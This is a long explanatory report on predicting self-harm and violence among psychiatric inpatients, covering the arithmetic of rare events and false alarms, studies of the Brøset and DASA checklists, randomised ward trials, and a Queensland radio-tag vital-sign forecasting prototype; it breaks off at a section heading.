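# Using AI to predict self-harm and violence in psychiatric inpatients: accuracy, false alarms and clinician oversight

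## Secure wards, risk assessment and the arithmetic of rare events

Nurses and doctors in psychiatric hospitals have long used their judgement, sometimes with a paper checklist, to estimate whether a patient will injure themselves or attack someone else. Researchers now also test software that uses data from body sensors, bedroom cameras, electronic records or daily questionnaires and aims to warn staff early enough for them to help. Much of the difficulty is that these events are rare. On any given day nearly all patients do not harm themselves or anyone else, so even a fairly accurate tool gives most of its warnings about people who were not going to do either.

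Much of this work takes place on secure units, which are locked psychiatric or forensic wards or institutions that patients cannot leave freely. Forensic psychiatry treats people who have come through the courts and others whom general hospitals consider too dangerous to manage. *Mental health inpatient settings* (2024), a report by the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), describes England's three levels of secure care. High-secure hospitals hold adults who need special conditions because of the risk they pose to others, some of whom have criminal convictions. Medium- and low-secure units take people who pose a serious or significant risk to others and whose escape the hospital must prevent or impede. Outside the secure system, psychiatric intensive care units look after patients who are a risk to themselves or others and need closer care than an ordinary acute ward can give.

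Other countries categorise secure care differently, but the patients are similar. Brøset, a high-secure unit in Norway that shares its name with a widely used violence checklist, takes people sentenced to psychiatric care and people whom general psychiatric wards could not manage. Most are admitted involuntarily, according to *Occurrence of post traumatic stress symptoms*, a study of the unit's nurses. *Zero violence or zero seclusion* (Tong, Gibbons and colleagues, 2022) reports that most patients in Ireland's secure forensic service have a severe illness such as schizophrenia, often with drug problems as well.

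### What counts as an incident, and how often one happens

HSSIB defines self-harm as any behaviour by which someone harms themselves, and adds that it may help the person cope with difficult thoughts and feelings. The definition includes suicide attempts and acts with no wish to die. "Violence" is defined even more loosely. Many studies count verbal threats, some count damage to property, and some count only physical assaults.

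The choice of outcome affects how rare the predicted event is. *Frequency and severity of aggressive incidents in acute psychiatric wards in Switzerland* (2007) reports that staff recorded 760 aggressive incidents, or 1.83 per 100 days of treatment. The rate was 0.61 for physical attacks on people and 0.14 for incidents in which the victim needed treatment. A tool built to predict "aggression" on those wards would therefore have about thirteen times as many events to predict as a tool built to predict injury.

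The proportion of inpatients recorded as violent or aggressive varies widely between studies. *Is mental health staff training in de-escalation techniques effective* reports a meta-analysis of 35 studies and 23,972 inpatients, in which 17% committed at least one act of violence against another person. It also cites a German survey from 2019 in which 7.9% of all admitted patients, but 20.5% of forensic ones, behaved aggressively towards others. The forensic wards nonetheless had fewer incidents per bed than general adult psychiatry. A larger share of their patients were aggressive probably because forensic patients stay much longer and so have more time to have a first incident. In south London, 679 of 2,524 inpatients (27%) had a recorded violent or aggressive incident, according to *Consistency of Violence* (McIvor, Payne-Gill and colleagues, 2023). Some of the variation comes from record-keeping.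 *Incidents of aggression in German psychiatric hospitals* attributes one hospital's unusually low rate to staff who had only just begun to report incidents.

Rates of self-harm vary even more. Of 522 patients on British acute wards, one in ten self-harmed and 4% attempted suicide within two weeks of admission, according to *Patient characteristics and behaviours associated with self-harm and attempted suicide* (2012). *Self-harm on a closed psychiatric ward* (Kool and Jaspers, 2022) reports that 20 of 27 patients on a closed intensive-treatment ward in The Hague self-harmed over about sixteen months. In Ontario's forensic system, only about 4% of patients self-harmed over a year. *Self-harming behaviors and forensic system-related factors* attributes the low figure partly to the inclusion of outpatients, and partly to earlier studies' small samples and longer look-back periods.

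A daily warning needs a different figure, the number of incidents per patient per day. At Brøset in 2006, a bad year, staff experienced 13.8 threats or acts of violence per bed, or 3.8 per 100 bed-days. *Reducing violence and aggression* describes a 20-bed men's acute ward in Manchester that averaged 21.3 incidents a month before an improvement project, or about 3.5 per 100 bed-days if every bed was full. An economic model in *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives* assumes 0.94 self-harm incidents per 100 occupied bed-days on adult acute wards. Serious suicide-related events are far rarer. Patient Safety Learning's *Suicide and attempted suicide within inpatient psychiatric units* (2026) summarises a study of Pennsylvania hospitals that found 143 such events on psychiatric units at 50 facilities in ten years, roughly one per facility every three and a half years.

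Incidents also cluster. In the 2012 British sample they came soon after admission, and some patients harmed themselves several times in one day. *Estimating the link between service-user patient safety perceptions, incidents and subsequent contagion* discusses how one incident may make further incidents on the same ward more likely.

### How staff keep watch

The main safeguard is observation, which ranges from checking on a patient at intervals, for instance every 15 minutes, to continuous observation. HSSIB defines continuous observation as one or more staff engaging with and watching a patient without a break to reduce the risk of self-harm. Staff are supposed to engage with patients during both kinds. When HSSIB investigators watched observations being carried out, they found that thoroughness and conversation with patients varied. Managers also told them that teams that lacked confidence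 were prescribing continuous observation too readily.

The rest depends on what staff know about the patient. Nurses learn a patient's risk cues, the signs that the patient may be close to self-harm or violence, and pass them on at handover between shifts. But on some of the wards HSSIB visited, at least half the staff were temporary, and those on one-off shifts did not know the patients' histories. In one secure unit, staff who knew a patient well could see the patient's anger building and calm it, but a newly registered nurse missed the cues and was assaulted by the patient. In another case, a patient who needed constant observation was left alone because the ward was short-staffed, and came to harm.

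Close observation also fails to prevent some suicides. *The management of patients who self-harm in adult inpatient mental health settings*, a 2025 study of English hospital policies, notes that 28% of the 1,052 inpatients who died by suicide in the UK between 2011 and 2021 were under enhanced observation at the time. Their services had recognised the risk but could not prevent the deaths. The figure does not measure how well observation works overall, because it excludes the patients whom observation kept alive.

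The most recent official account of practice in England is HSSIB's *Mental health* (2026), published on 26 November, which examines the care of one person who self-harmed on a mental health ward. Its investigators set out to understand how hospitals keep such patients safe while respecting their dignity and human rights. In its overview of the *Mental health* investigations, HSSIB lists four areas in which the hospital trust could improve:

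- writing down, together with the patient, what distresses them, how they communicate and what helps, and getting that information to everyone who cares for them
- equipment and clothing that let patients with obesity-related needs keep their dignity and independence
- help for ward teams in responding to repeated self-harm, where immediate safety can pull against therapy, dignity and the least restrictive care
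- support for staff during and after long periods of high-risk care

All four concern whether staff know the patient and have the time, skill and support to act on what they know. None requires a better forecast. A warning tool would have to fit into the staff's work.

### What a flag can lead to

A flag is a tool's warning that a patient is at raised risk. Its consequences depend on what the ward attaches to it. Di Lorenzo, Mordenti and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Directed Aggressive Behavior and Safety Measures in an Acute Psychiatric Ward*, describe a ladder of this kind in Modena, Italy, where staff assign each patient a level of suicide risk at admission. Low risk brings observation and supportive contact. Moderate risk adds individual supervision, frequent monitoring, safety checks of the surroundings and a daily review by the whole team. At high risk, someone supervises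 the patient around the clock. Of the 370 patients in the study, 22 harmed themselves and 97 were aggressive towards others, with 11 people in both groups. (English services have been moving away from such ladders for suicide and self-harm; HSSIB reported in 2024 that one change was the removal of automated predictive elements.)

When a patient seems close to violence, staff first try to de-escalate by talking, listening and removing whatever is making things worse. *Examining the role of staff and team communication* (2025) reports that this fails in about a third of cases. Staff may then physically restrain the patient, seclude them in a locked room or inject them with sedatives against their will. These measures, like continuous observation, are called restrictive interventions because they limit a patient's freedom. Mental health wards in England use restraint about 60,000 times a year.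 *A longitudinal analysis of the prevalence of restrictive interventions involving women* (2026) reports that 371 per 1,000 women detained in England experienced a restrictive intervention in 2024–25, up from 187 in 2017–18, though better reporting may explain part of the rise.

These measures can injure people. *The Forensic Supplement to the interRAI Mental Health Assessment Instrument* warns of fatal blood clots in patients restrained for long periods, lasting psychological damage from seclusion, and injuries to the staff involved. The measures can also provoke violence. HSSIB's 2024 investigators observed a patient whom staff had recently restrained to give medication. The patient grew agitated as the next dose approached and reacted violently when staff came near, because restraint brought back an earlier trauma that nobody on the shift knew about.

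Both kinds of error do harm. A miss, an event that no flag preceded, can leave a patient injured or dead, or a nurse or another patient hurt. With a false alarm, a flag that no event follows, a patient can lose privacy, leave or liberty over something they were never going to do, and a short-staffed ward loses a nurse's time with other patients. Tong and colleagues describe services under heavy pressure to use less seclusion while the law still obliges them to keep patients and staff safe. A prediction tool can help them do both only if it is accurate enough.

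### Measuring a warning

Suppose a tool gives each patient a score every morning for the coming 24 hours. Those 24 hours are the prediction horizon, the period ahead that a forecast covers. The tool raises a flag when the score reaches a set value, the threshold. Four quantities then describe its performance:

- The base rate is the share of the periods or patients assessed in which the event occurs.
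- Sensitivity is the share of actual events that the tool flagged beforehand. Machine-learning papers call it recall.
- Specificity is the share of event-free cases that the tool correctly left unflagged.
- Positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, is the share of flags that are followed by the event.

Lowering the threshold catches more events and raises more false alarms, so sensitivity goes up as specificity goes down. A nurse looking at a flag wants to know the PPV, and that depends on the base rate as well as on the tool:

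PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The top line is the share of all cases that are true flags. The bottom line adds the false ones.

A hypothetical 20-bed ward that is full for 50 days has 1,000 patient-days. If an event occurs on 10 of them, close to the self-harm rate in the economic model above, a tool with 80% sensitivity flags 8 and misses 2. With 80% specificity, it also flags a fifth of the 990 uneventful days, producing 198 false alarms. Staff therefore receive 206 flags, about four a day, of which only 8 are correct, so the PPV is about 4%.

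An event is still nearly four times as likely on a flagged day as on an average day, and on unflagged days the risk falls to about a quarter of one per cent. If a flag means that a nurse sits down with the patient for ten minutes, four conversations a day may be a good use of time. But if it means seclusion, the ward would lock someone up without cause 198 times to act on 8 correct flags.

Suppose the hospital wants at least half its flags to be right, with the same sensitivity. There would still be 8 true flags, so there could be at most 8 false ones across the 990 uneventful days. That requires a specificity of at least 982/990, or about 99.2%, which means cutting the false-alarm rate from 20% to about 0.8%.

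A higher base rate also increases the proportion of alarms that are correct, even if the tool itself doesn't improve. The table applies 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity to the frequencies given earlier. The daily rates are approximate because one patient can have several incidents in a day.

| Event and period | Base rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression after which the victim needs treatment, Swiss acute wards, per day | 0.14% | 0.5% |
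| Physical attack on a person, Swiss acute wards, per day | 0.6% | 2% |
| The invented example, per day | 1% | 4% |
| Any aggressive incident, Swiss acute wards, per day | 1.8% | 7% |
| Threat or violence, Brøset in 2006, per day | 3.8% | 14% |
| Any aggression towards others, German forensic inpatients, over 2019 | 20.5% | 51% |

A tool can reach a high positive predictive value by predicting something common, such as a raised voice, or by covering a longer period with each forecast. Shorter periods lower it. A tool that issued a forecast every three minutes would make 480 a day for each patient, and at 80% specificity about 96 of them would be false alarms.

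Papers often summarise a tool's accuracy with the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a random case with the event than to a random case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The AUC covers every threshold and does not depend on the base rate, so a high value can go with a very low PPV. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the tool in the example has an AUC of about 0.88, which many papers would call good. The version whose alarms are right half the time would need an AUC of about 0.99.

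Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated tool assigns a 5% risk to each of a hundred patient-days, an event should occur on about five of them. A tool can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated, for instance if it reports double the true risk for every case. Poor calibration is common when a model moves to a hospital with a different base rate, which is one reason to ask for external validation, a test on patients from a hospital that supplied none of the training data.

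If ward staff respond to a flag by calming the patient and no incident follows, the record shows a false alarm. Effective responses therefore make the tool look less accurate. Researchers can avoid this by hiding the scores from staff during a trial, but then they can't learn whether the warnings help.

### Prediction, detection and timing

Detection means recognising behaviour already under way. A system that detects a struggle in a bedroom and alerts a nurse may save a life, but we can learn little from its accuracy about whether anyone could have predicted the struggle an hour earlier. The event itself produces the signals that are easiest to pick up, so researchers who claim to predict behaviour have to show that their data stop before it starts.

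Ranking patients by risk also differs from forecasting when an event will happen. In the 2012 British study, younger patients and those with a history of self-harm were more likely to harm themselves on the ward. Those facts help staff decide whom to worry about, but not when, because they don't change from day to day. Aggression, attempts to leave the ward and refusal of medication, which change from day to day, often came shortly before an incident.

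Studies that pool many days from many patients can blur the difference between identifying which patients are at high risk and predicting when. If a handful of patients account for most incidents, a model that has only learned to identify them will score their days above everyone else's and achieve a high AUC, but nurses will already know who those patients are. Comparing days with and without incidents for the same patient is a harder test, and it is closer to what a nurse needs to know at the start of a shift.

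## The nurse's checklist: a Danish secure institution

At the start of a shift, nurses can already use a one-page tool, the Brøset Violence Checklist (BVC), to judge which patients may soon become violent. Norwegian researchers developed it in 1995. It has six items: confusion, irritability, boisterousness, verbal threats, physical threats and attacks on objects. Each item scores 1 if present and 0 if absent. Nurses use the total, from 0 to 6, to forecast violence over the next 24 hours.

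*Effects of Implementing the Short-Term Assessment of Risk and Treatability*, a study from a Danish forensic department, gives the standard guidelines for acting on the score. A score of 0 means low risk. At 1 or 2, staff should take preventive measures, and at 3 or more, they should take them immediately and activate plans for managing an attack.

*The Brøset Violence Checklist* (Linaker, Bush Iversen and colleagues, 2000) scores a behaviour 0 if it is normal for a well-known patient, and 1 only if it has increased. This matters a great deal on long-stay units, because someone who has been confused for months gets no point for their usual confusion.

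The Dynamic Appraisal of Situational Aggression (DASA) is based on the BVC and was first used in a secure forensic hospital in Melbourne. It has seven items, scored like those on the BVC: irritability, impulsivity, unwillingness to follow directions, sensitivity to perceived provocation, anger when staff refuse a request, negative attitudes and verbal threats. Only irritability and verbal threats appear on both lists. Most of the other DASA items describe friction between the patient and the people around them. A total of 4 or more usually counts as high risk.

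Any AI tool has to beat these two checklists to be worth its cost. The developers of PRIME, an Ontario model that uses hospital records, compare it with the DASA. The checklists take a few minutes and need no equipment, but they depend on what staff notice and how they interpret it, so any bias in their judgement affects the score. Both checklists are meant for aggression towards others, and the Modena ward described earlier rates suicide risk on a separate scale. Di Lorenzo and colleagues found that each step up that scale multiplied the odds of self-directed aggression by about 4.6, though they had only 22 such cases and call the result exploratory.

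### Two and a half years of scores at Kofoedsminde

Kofoedsminde is Denmark's only secure residence for people with intellectual disabilities who have committed severe offences such as murder, rape or arson. Danish law does not hold them criminally responsible, so courts sentence them to care and treatment instead of punishment. The institution is not a hospital, and its staff are mainly social educators, although three-quarters of residents also have a psychiatric diagnosis. Four in five residents experienced abuse or neglect while growing up. Residents stay for 6.7 years on average, and some have been there for more than 20.

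Staff there have used the BVC routinely since 2009, scoring every resident at the end of each eight-hour shift. Hvidhjelm and Holst (2025), in *Predictive Validity of the Brøset Violence Checklist in a Secured Institution*, analysed 153,262 assessments of 102 residents, 92 of them men, from April 2017 to September 2019. Of the scheduled assessments, 18% were missing. They compared the scores with 1,325 severe incidents, defined as those scoring at least 9 on a 22-point severity scale that staff fill in after an incident. Staff were among the targets in 87% of these incidents.

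The AUC was 0.61, not much better than guessing. The next table gives the results at three thresholds. The last two columns are calculated from the PPV and sensitivity.

| Flag at a score of | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | False alarms per true flag | Severe incidents missed, out of 1,325 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 26.3% | 95.1% | 4.9% | about 19 | about 977 |
| 3 or more | 15.7% | 98.8% | 10.7% | about 8 | about 1,117 |
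| 6 | 4.7% | 99.9% | 24.8% | about 3 | about 1,263 |

Severe incidents followed roughly 0.9% of all assessments, so a resident who scored at least 1 was about five times as likely as average to be violent, and one who scored 6 was more than 25 times as likely. The number of flags was manageable. Across the whole institution, a threshold of 1 produced eight or nine flags a day, and a threshold of 3 produced a little over two.

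The misses are the larger problem. Nearly three-quarters of severe incidents came after a score of 0, the lowest possible, so no threshold can catch them. These misses are also why the AUC is low. If we pick one assessment that preceded an incident and one that did not, both will be 0 about 70% of the time, and the AUC counts each tie as half a success, the same as guessing at random.

Hvidhjelm and Holst nevertheless conclude that the BVC is reliable for ruling out violence. They note that, at a threshold of 1, no incident followed 99.3% of unflagged assessments (the negative predictive value). But violence was so rare that predicting no violence at every assessment would have been right about 99.1% of the time. A score of 0 lowered the estimated risk only from about 0.9% to 0.7%.

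The paper also reports results by shift. Results were worst at night, with a sensitivity of 13.5% at a threshold of 1, probably because staff see little of residents who are asleep or in their rooms. The evening figures look much better but are inconsistent with the overall table. Evening specificity is reported as 98.2% at a score of 6. If a third of all assessments had a specificity that low, overall specificity could not exceed about 99.4%, but the table gives 99.9%. The overall figures are safer to use, and they agree with the reported AUC.

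### Why other wards report better results

Most published results for the BVC are much stronger. *Short-term risk assessment in the long term* (2023), a review of 62 studies from 23 countries, reports a pooled AUC of 0.826 from 15 of them. Hvidhjelm and Roger Almvik, who helped develop the checklist, are among its authors. According to the review, services score and use the BVC in many different ways, which makes the pooled figure hard to interpret.

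The DASA had middling accuracy in its largest study, *Violence risk prediction in mental health inpatient settings* (Moscovici, Farrokhi and colleagues, 2024). The study covered 3,819 patients admitted to a Toronto psychiatric hospital between 2016 and 2019, for whom nurses recorded 88,124 scores. It followed each patient for up to 60 days and counted only the first violent incident, which could be verbal. About 17% of patients had one, and 82% of these first incidents happened within two weeks of admission. The AUC was 0.73 overall, 0.75 on acute units, 0.71 on forensic units and 0.66 on geriatric units, where many patients had dementia or similar conditions and the DASA's items may fit less well.

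In Modena, Di Lorenzo and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.841 for the BVC, but they used the score at admission to predict whether the patient would be aggressive towards anyone at any point in the stay. The table compares the three studies. The Toronto sensitivity, specificity and PPV come from the paper's counts of scores with and without an incident.

| | Kofoedsminde, BVC of 1 or more | Toronto, DASA of 4 or more | Modena, BVC of 2 or more |
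|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Severe incident | First violent incident, including verbal | Any aggression towards others |
| Prediction horizon | 24 hours | 24 hours | Whole stay |
| Base rate | 0.9% | 0.7% | 26% |
| AUC | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Sensitivity | 26% | 39% | 96% |
| Specificity | 95% | 93% | 57% |
| PPV | 5% | 4% | 44% |

DASA scores separated patients clearly better in Toronto than at Kofoedsminde, as measured by AUC, but their PPV was slightly lower. At this threshold, Toronto nurses would have had about 27 false alarms for each correct flag. Even the highest scores were followed by violence only about 5% of the time.

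Modena's PPV of 44% is mostly due to its higher base rate. With the same sensitivity and specificity but Kofoedsminde's base rate, it would be about 2%. The Modena staff also flagged 57% of admissions. Flagging this many may be reasonable for deciding which new patients to reassess at every shift, but it doesn't show which day will be dangerous. Half of the aggressive acts were verbal, and verbal threats are one of the checklist's items, so a patient who arrived shouting threats and kept shouting them would count as a successful prediction.

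Differences between the patients probably explain part of the gap in AUC. Base rates can't, because AUC doesn't depend on them. People on acute wards have often just arrived in a crisis, and their behaviour can change a lot from one day to the next. In Modena 92% of admissions scored at least 1, compared with 5% of assessments at Kofoedsminde. Staff know long-term residents well, so a resident's usual irritability should score 0 even if it leads to fights. Hvidhjelm and Holst add that aggression in people with intellectual disabilities may come from sensory overload or from not being able to make themselves understood, and the BVC has no item for either. Other forensic results are also lower than the pooled figure. Moscovici and colleagues cite an AUC of 0.69 for the BVC in Dutch forensic psychiatry.

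The Danish method may also have contributed. Hvidhjelm and Holst excluded scores and incidents that fell within 24 hours of an earlier incident or positive score, to avoid counting one escalation several times. Since incidents cluster, this rule would remove some of the hours in which a checklist is most likely to be right. It is unclear how much it changed the results, because the table implies that about 5.1% of assessments were positive, the same share as in the full dataset.

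None of this makes 0.61 an anomaly. *Aligning Assessment With Intervention*, an account of an improvement project on inpatient wards, cites a workplace safety report of 107 injuries. The recorded BVC score was 0 in 40 cases and 1 in another 16. The paper treats these low scores as a sign that staff were scoring carelessly. That may be so, but low scores would also be common if many assaults came without any of the six signs. At Kofoedsminde, staff recorded no provocation for about a third of severe incidents, and another 22.5% followed the refusal of something a resident wanted. A score from the end of the morning shift can't reflect a refusal later that afternoon.

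### Who is at risk, and when

The Danish data also allow a rough comparison of how useful it is to know the resident versus the day's score. In Hvidhjelm and Holst's statistical model, each extra point on the BVC raised the odds of violence by 61%. But residents differed widely in their underlying risk. At the same score, a resident whose underlying risk was one standard deviation above average had about five times the odds of an average resident, equivalent to three or four extra points.

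Researchers in Oxford tested how much risk factors that treatment might alter, such as anxiety and impulsivity, contribute to predicting violence. They recruited 89 inpatients, three-quarters of them on forensic wards, and built a web-based form with ten questions about these factors. Clinicians completed the form weekly on general wards and every four weeks on forensic wards. They made 624 assessments, and 93 violent incidents occurred within the following week or four weeks.

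A model with four fixed facts (age, sex, diagnosis and type of ward) had an AUC of 0.75. Adding the changeable factors raised it to 0.77, a difference well within the margin of error. None of the ten questions predicted violence on its own. Adding each patient's own tendency towards incidents, estimated from the same data, raised the AUC to 0.87. That estimate isn't available for a patient who has just arrived, but the increase shows how much of the apparent predictability came from a few people who were repeatedly involved.

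This is weaker evidence against the BVC and the DASA than it seems. Irritability can come and go in an afternoon, so an assessment every one to four weeks will mostly miss it. More than a quarter of the assessments scored 0 on everything. The sample was also small. Thirteen women accounted for 65 of the 93 incidents, so sex may appear important only because of a few individuals. The incident reports also often did not distinguish attackers from victims. Still, a model that uses changing data, whether from a form or a sensor, needs to be compared with one that uses only the fixed facts. Otherwise we can't tell whether the changing data added anything.

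### Incidents that staff prevented

In all the accuracy figures so far, an incident that staff averted counts as a false alarm.

Kaunomäki, Jokela and colleagues (2017), in *Interventions following a high violence risk assessment score*, studied how staff responded to high scores on an 18-bed admission ward in southern Finland. Over six months the staff recorded 217 DASA scores of 4 or more, for 64 patients, and took action after 91% of these scores. Of the 400 actions, 134 were extra doses of medication by mouth, 63 were seclusion and 43 were focused conversations with a nurse. Staff also gave 15 injections without consent and used mechanical restraint nine times.

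The hospital's reporting system recorded only 22 violent incidents on that ward in the same six months, so at least 195 of the 217 high scores were not followed by a reported incident. We can't tell from the records which of those patients would have been violent if staff had not intervened. If most would not have been, much of the seclusion and medication was needless.

The more forceful responses didn't clearly help either. Kaunomäki and colleagues compared each patient's score with the next day's. Seclusion and other legally regulated measures, extra medication and talks with a nurse were not significantly associated with a lower score. A mixed group of other responses, including walks, daily activities, visits from relatives and changes to regular medication, was significantly associated with a drop of about 0.7 points. Staff probably secluded the most disturbed patients, so this doesn't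 prove that a walk works better than seclusion, but it does give wards a reason to try a walk first.

Moscovici and colleagues found a similar pattern in Toronto, where 59% of patients with a high score received unscheduled medication, compared with 14% of those with a low score. They adjusted for this medication but had no data on anything else staff did. Their outcome measure may also err in the opposite direction, because it included both reported incidents and any seclusion or restraint for which staff gave harm to others as the reason. If a high score led staff to restrain someone who had not yet done anything, that could count as a correct prediction.

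If staff averted half of the severe incidents that would otherwise have followed a score of 3 or more, the Danish checklist's true PPV would be about 21% instead of 10.7%, and nearly four in five flags would still be false. Prevention is a weaker explanation for the missed incidents, because acting on a flag can't cause an incident that no flag preceded. At a threshold of 1, about 977 incidents occurred without a flag. For the checklist's real sensitivity to have been 80%, staff would have had to avert about nine in ten of the incidents it correctly predicted. Nothing in the Finnish study suggests that ward staff come close to that success rate.

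### Trials of daily assessment

A trial avoids this problem because researchers don't need to know which individual flags were correct. They assign some wards to use a checklist and others to carry on as before, then count incidents on both. If the checklist wards end up with less violence and coercion, patients and staff are better off, even if the PPV looks poor.

Abderhalden, Needham and colleagues (2008), in *Structured risk assessment and violence in acute psychiatric wards*, ran the first such trial, in German-speaking Switzerland. They invited 86 acute wards, and 62 declined. Of the rest, they randomly assigned four to use the checklist and five to wait. They separately followed five more that wanted to use it without being randomised. Each ward had a three-month baseline and then a three-month test period.

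During the test period, nurses scored every new patient twice a day for the first three days. They used a Swiss version of the BVC that adds the nurse's own overall judgement and runs from 0 to 12. According to the form, one in ten patients scoring 7 to 9 would physically attack someone during the next shift, as would one in four scoring 10 to 12. For scores of 7 to 9, the researchers suggested that staff discuss a list of possible measures, from conversation or a walk to seclusion. For scores of 10 to 12, they recommended a meeting of the whole clinical team.

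Severe aggressive incidents fell by 41% on the checklist wards and by 15% on the waiting wards. Physical attacks fell by 42% and 7% respectively. Coercive measures fell by 27% on the checklist wards and rose by 10% on the waiting wards. The wards that had chosen the checklist themselves improved the most, with 52% fewer severe incidents and 60% fewer coercive measures, though this may be due more to motivated staff than to the checklist.

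These nurses were working with warnings that they knew to be wrong at least three times out of four, and coercion still went down.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The checklist wards started out worse. Staff on all four called aggression a big or very big problem, compared with staff on two of the five waiting wards, and wards going through a bad period tend to improve anyway. The checklist wards' rate of coercion began at more than twice that of the waiting wards and was still higher at the end, at 1.75 measures per 100 patient-days against 1.20. The main statistical test treated patients as independent of one another, although the trial randomised only nine wards, so its very small p-values overstate the certainty. The rate of the most severe incidents did not fall.

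Under-reporting doesn't seem to explain the result. The researchers searched the notes from 460 patient-days and found five incidents that staff hadn't reported, all minor.

In *Aggression and seclusion on acute psychiatric wards*, Van de Sande, Nijman and colleagues (2011) tested a fuller programme on four wards in Rotterdam, with 597 patients. After a ten-week baseline, they randomly chose two of the wards to use it for 30 weeks. Nurses there filled in the BVC and a short scale of everyday functioning for each patient every day, which took about five minutes. They also filled in longer scales once a week. Unlike the Swiss nurses, they continued for the whole admission, and the team discussed the results daily.

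Aggressive incidents on those two wards fell from 4.9 a week to 1.7, while on the comparison wards they rose from 3.5 to 3.9. Time in seclusion fell from 4.2% of all patient-hours to 1.7%, compared with a fall from 3.8% to 2.7% on the other wards. Neither the number of seclusions nor the number of people secluded fell significantly. Patients were secluded about as often, but for less time. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest that the daily scores helped staff notice when someone had calmed down. An accuracy study would not have detected that benefit, because it only measures whether high scores come before violence.

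This trial has weaknesses too. It covered four wards in one hospital, and before it began, 88% of patients on the checklist wards were there involuntarily, compared with 43% on the others. The nurses who filled in the checklist also recorded the incidents, and they knew which group they were in.

Later evidence is less encouraging. *Aggression in Psychiatric Wards* (Hvidhjelm, Sestoft and colleagues, 2016) compared seven Danish wards that introduced the BVC with eight others, allocated partly at random. The odds of aggression were 45% lower with the checklist, but the confidence interval ran from a 79% reduction to a 43% increase, so the result is compatible with either a large benefit or none. *Risk assessment for aggressive behaviour in schizophrenia*, a Cochrane review by Välimäki, Lantta and Kontio (2024), concluded that the available evidence does not show that structured risk assessment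 is effective for people with schizophrenia or similar illnesses.

The two randomised trials make it plausible that regular scoring reduces aggression on acute wards, but neither tests the score on its own. Staff on the checklist wards were also prompted to discuss their patients and, in Switzerland, given a list of things to try. No ward in either trial held the same discussions without a score. If most of the benefit came from the discussions, replacing the checklist with a more accurate algorithm would change little, and could do harm if staff then talked less. If the benefit came from directing attention to the right patients, better accuracy should help. To find out, researchers would have to give two groups of wards the same routine for responding to flags but different tools for raising them.

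## Forecasting vital signs from radio tags: the Queensland prototype

A checklist score depends on what a nurse has seen, and at night nurses see little of patients who are alone in their rooms. In *AI enabled RPM for Mental Health Facility* (2022), Shaik, Tao and colleagues in Queensland propose filling that gap with radio tags in patients' clothing. (RPM stands for remote patient monitoring.) Their system would measure heart rate, breathing and movement without touching the patient, forecast heart rate and breathing for the next three hours, and send the results to a nurse's tablet. The researchers intend it for patients in secure units who are aggressive or agitated, or who may have had too much sedation, and expect it to help staff prevent self-harm and violence.

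The paper, a seven-page contribution to a workshop in Sydney, describes a design. It does not report the number of participants, the number of incidents or an error figure for either of its two models. Any evidence that the design would work has to come from other studies, some by the same group.

### Reading a heartbeat by radio

Passive radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags have no battery. They draw power from radio waves sent by a reader on the wall and reflect a signal back. The reader records the returning signal's strength and phase, the point in the wave's cycle at which it arrives. At the frequencies Australian readers use, one wavelength is about 33 cm. A tag that moves 1 cm towards the reader shortens the round trip by 2 cm and shifts the phase by about 22 degrees, so even small limb movements change the signal.

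Detecting a heartbeat requires a further technique, near-field coherent sensing, which researchers at Cornell University developed. In *Remote Patient Monitoring Using Radio Frequency Identification (RFID) Technology and Machine Learning*, Tao, Shaik and colleagues (2021) explain that movements on and inside the body alter the strength and phase of the reflected signal if they occur within about 10 cm of the tag's antenna. The tag therefore has to sit close to the heart, but the reader can be further away. A resting heart beats about once a second and a breath takes several seconds, so software can separate the two rhythms.

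In the 2022 design, a patient wears four tags: one on the chest to detect the heartbeat, one on the abdomen to detect breathing, and one each on an arm and the opposite ankle to track limb movement. Two readers hang on the side walls of a laboratory room used in place of a ward. Shaik and colleagues labelled the physical activities by hand and added each person's age, sex, height and weight to the data. They do not explain how they converted the signal into beats or breaths per minute.

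### The three-hour forecast

The software divides the readings into one-hour windows. Every 15 minutes, it uses the previous 75 minutes of readings to predict heart rate and breathing up to three hours ahead. At 2 pm, for example, it would use the readings since 12.45 to make predictions up to 5 pm.

The model is a multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest kinds of neural network, with three hidden layers between input and output. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds them up with a constant, and passes on the result if it is positive or zero if it is not. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap between the predicted and the actual value:

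MAE = (1/n) × Σ |predicted − actual|

If the model predicts heart rates of 80, 85 and 90 and the true values are 82, 85 and 102, the gaps are 2, 0 and 12, and the MAE is about 4.7 beats per minute. The researchers also mention the mean squared error, which squares each gap before averaging and so gives large misses more weight.

Both measures compare one vital sign with another, so they cannot be used to calculate sensitivity or specificity for self-harm or violence. The group would need a record of incidents to do that.

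### Recognising ten everyday activities

A second network of the same type classifies the patient's current activity, using ten categories of ordinary movement: standing still, sitting, lying down, walking, running, climbing stairs, bending at the waist, raising the arms in front, bending the knees, and jumping back and forth. It gives each activity a probability, and a threshold determines which label applies. Pacing would presumably count as walking, and there is no category for a struggle or self-harm.

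The 2022 workshop paper doesn't report this classifier's accuracy either, but the group tested similar classifiers that year. *FedStack* (Shaik, Tao and colleagues, 2022) used public recordings from ten healthy volunteers who performed twelve activities, including all ten above. Its best type of local model had an average balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.99. A single sensor on the right wrist did about as well as all three sensors the volunteers wore.

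These were battery-powered motion sensors strapped to the body, though, and they measure acceleration and rotation directly, whereas with radio tags the software has to estimate movement from reflections. The group also trained and tested each local model on recordings of the same volunteer, so the result applies only to someone who has already supplied labelled examples. It also discarded all recordings of volunteers doing none of the twelve activities. On a ward, such periods would make up a good part of the day, and the software would have to give them some label or learn to leave them unlabelled.

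The only relevant test of passive tags on real inpatients was a 2017 study in which other Australian researchers attached them to older people's clothing to prevent falls. Shaik and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 81.4% and a PPV of 66.8% for recognising when someone got out of a bed or chair, which means the system missed nearly a fifth of these movements and a third of its alarms were false. Getting out of bed is far easier to detect than violence is to predict, because it is common, easy to define and already under way when the alarm sounds.

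### What the group measured with its own tags

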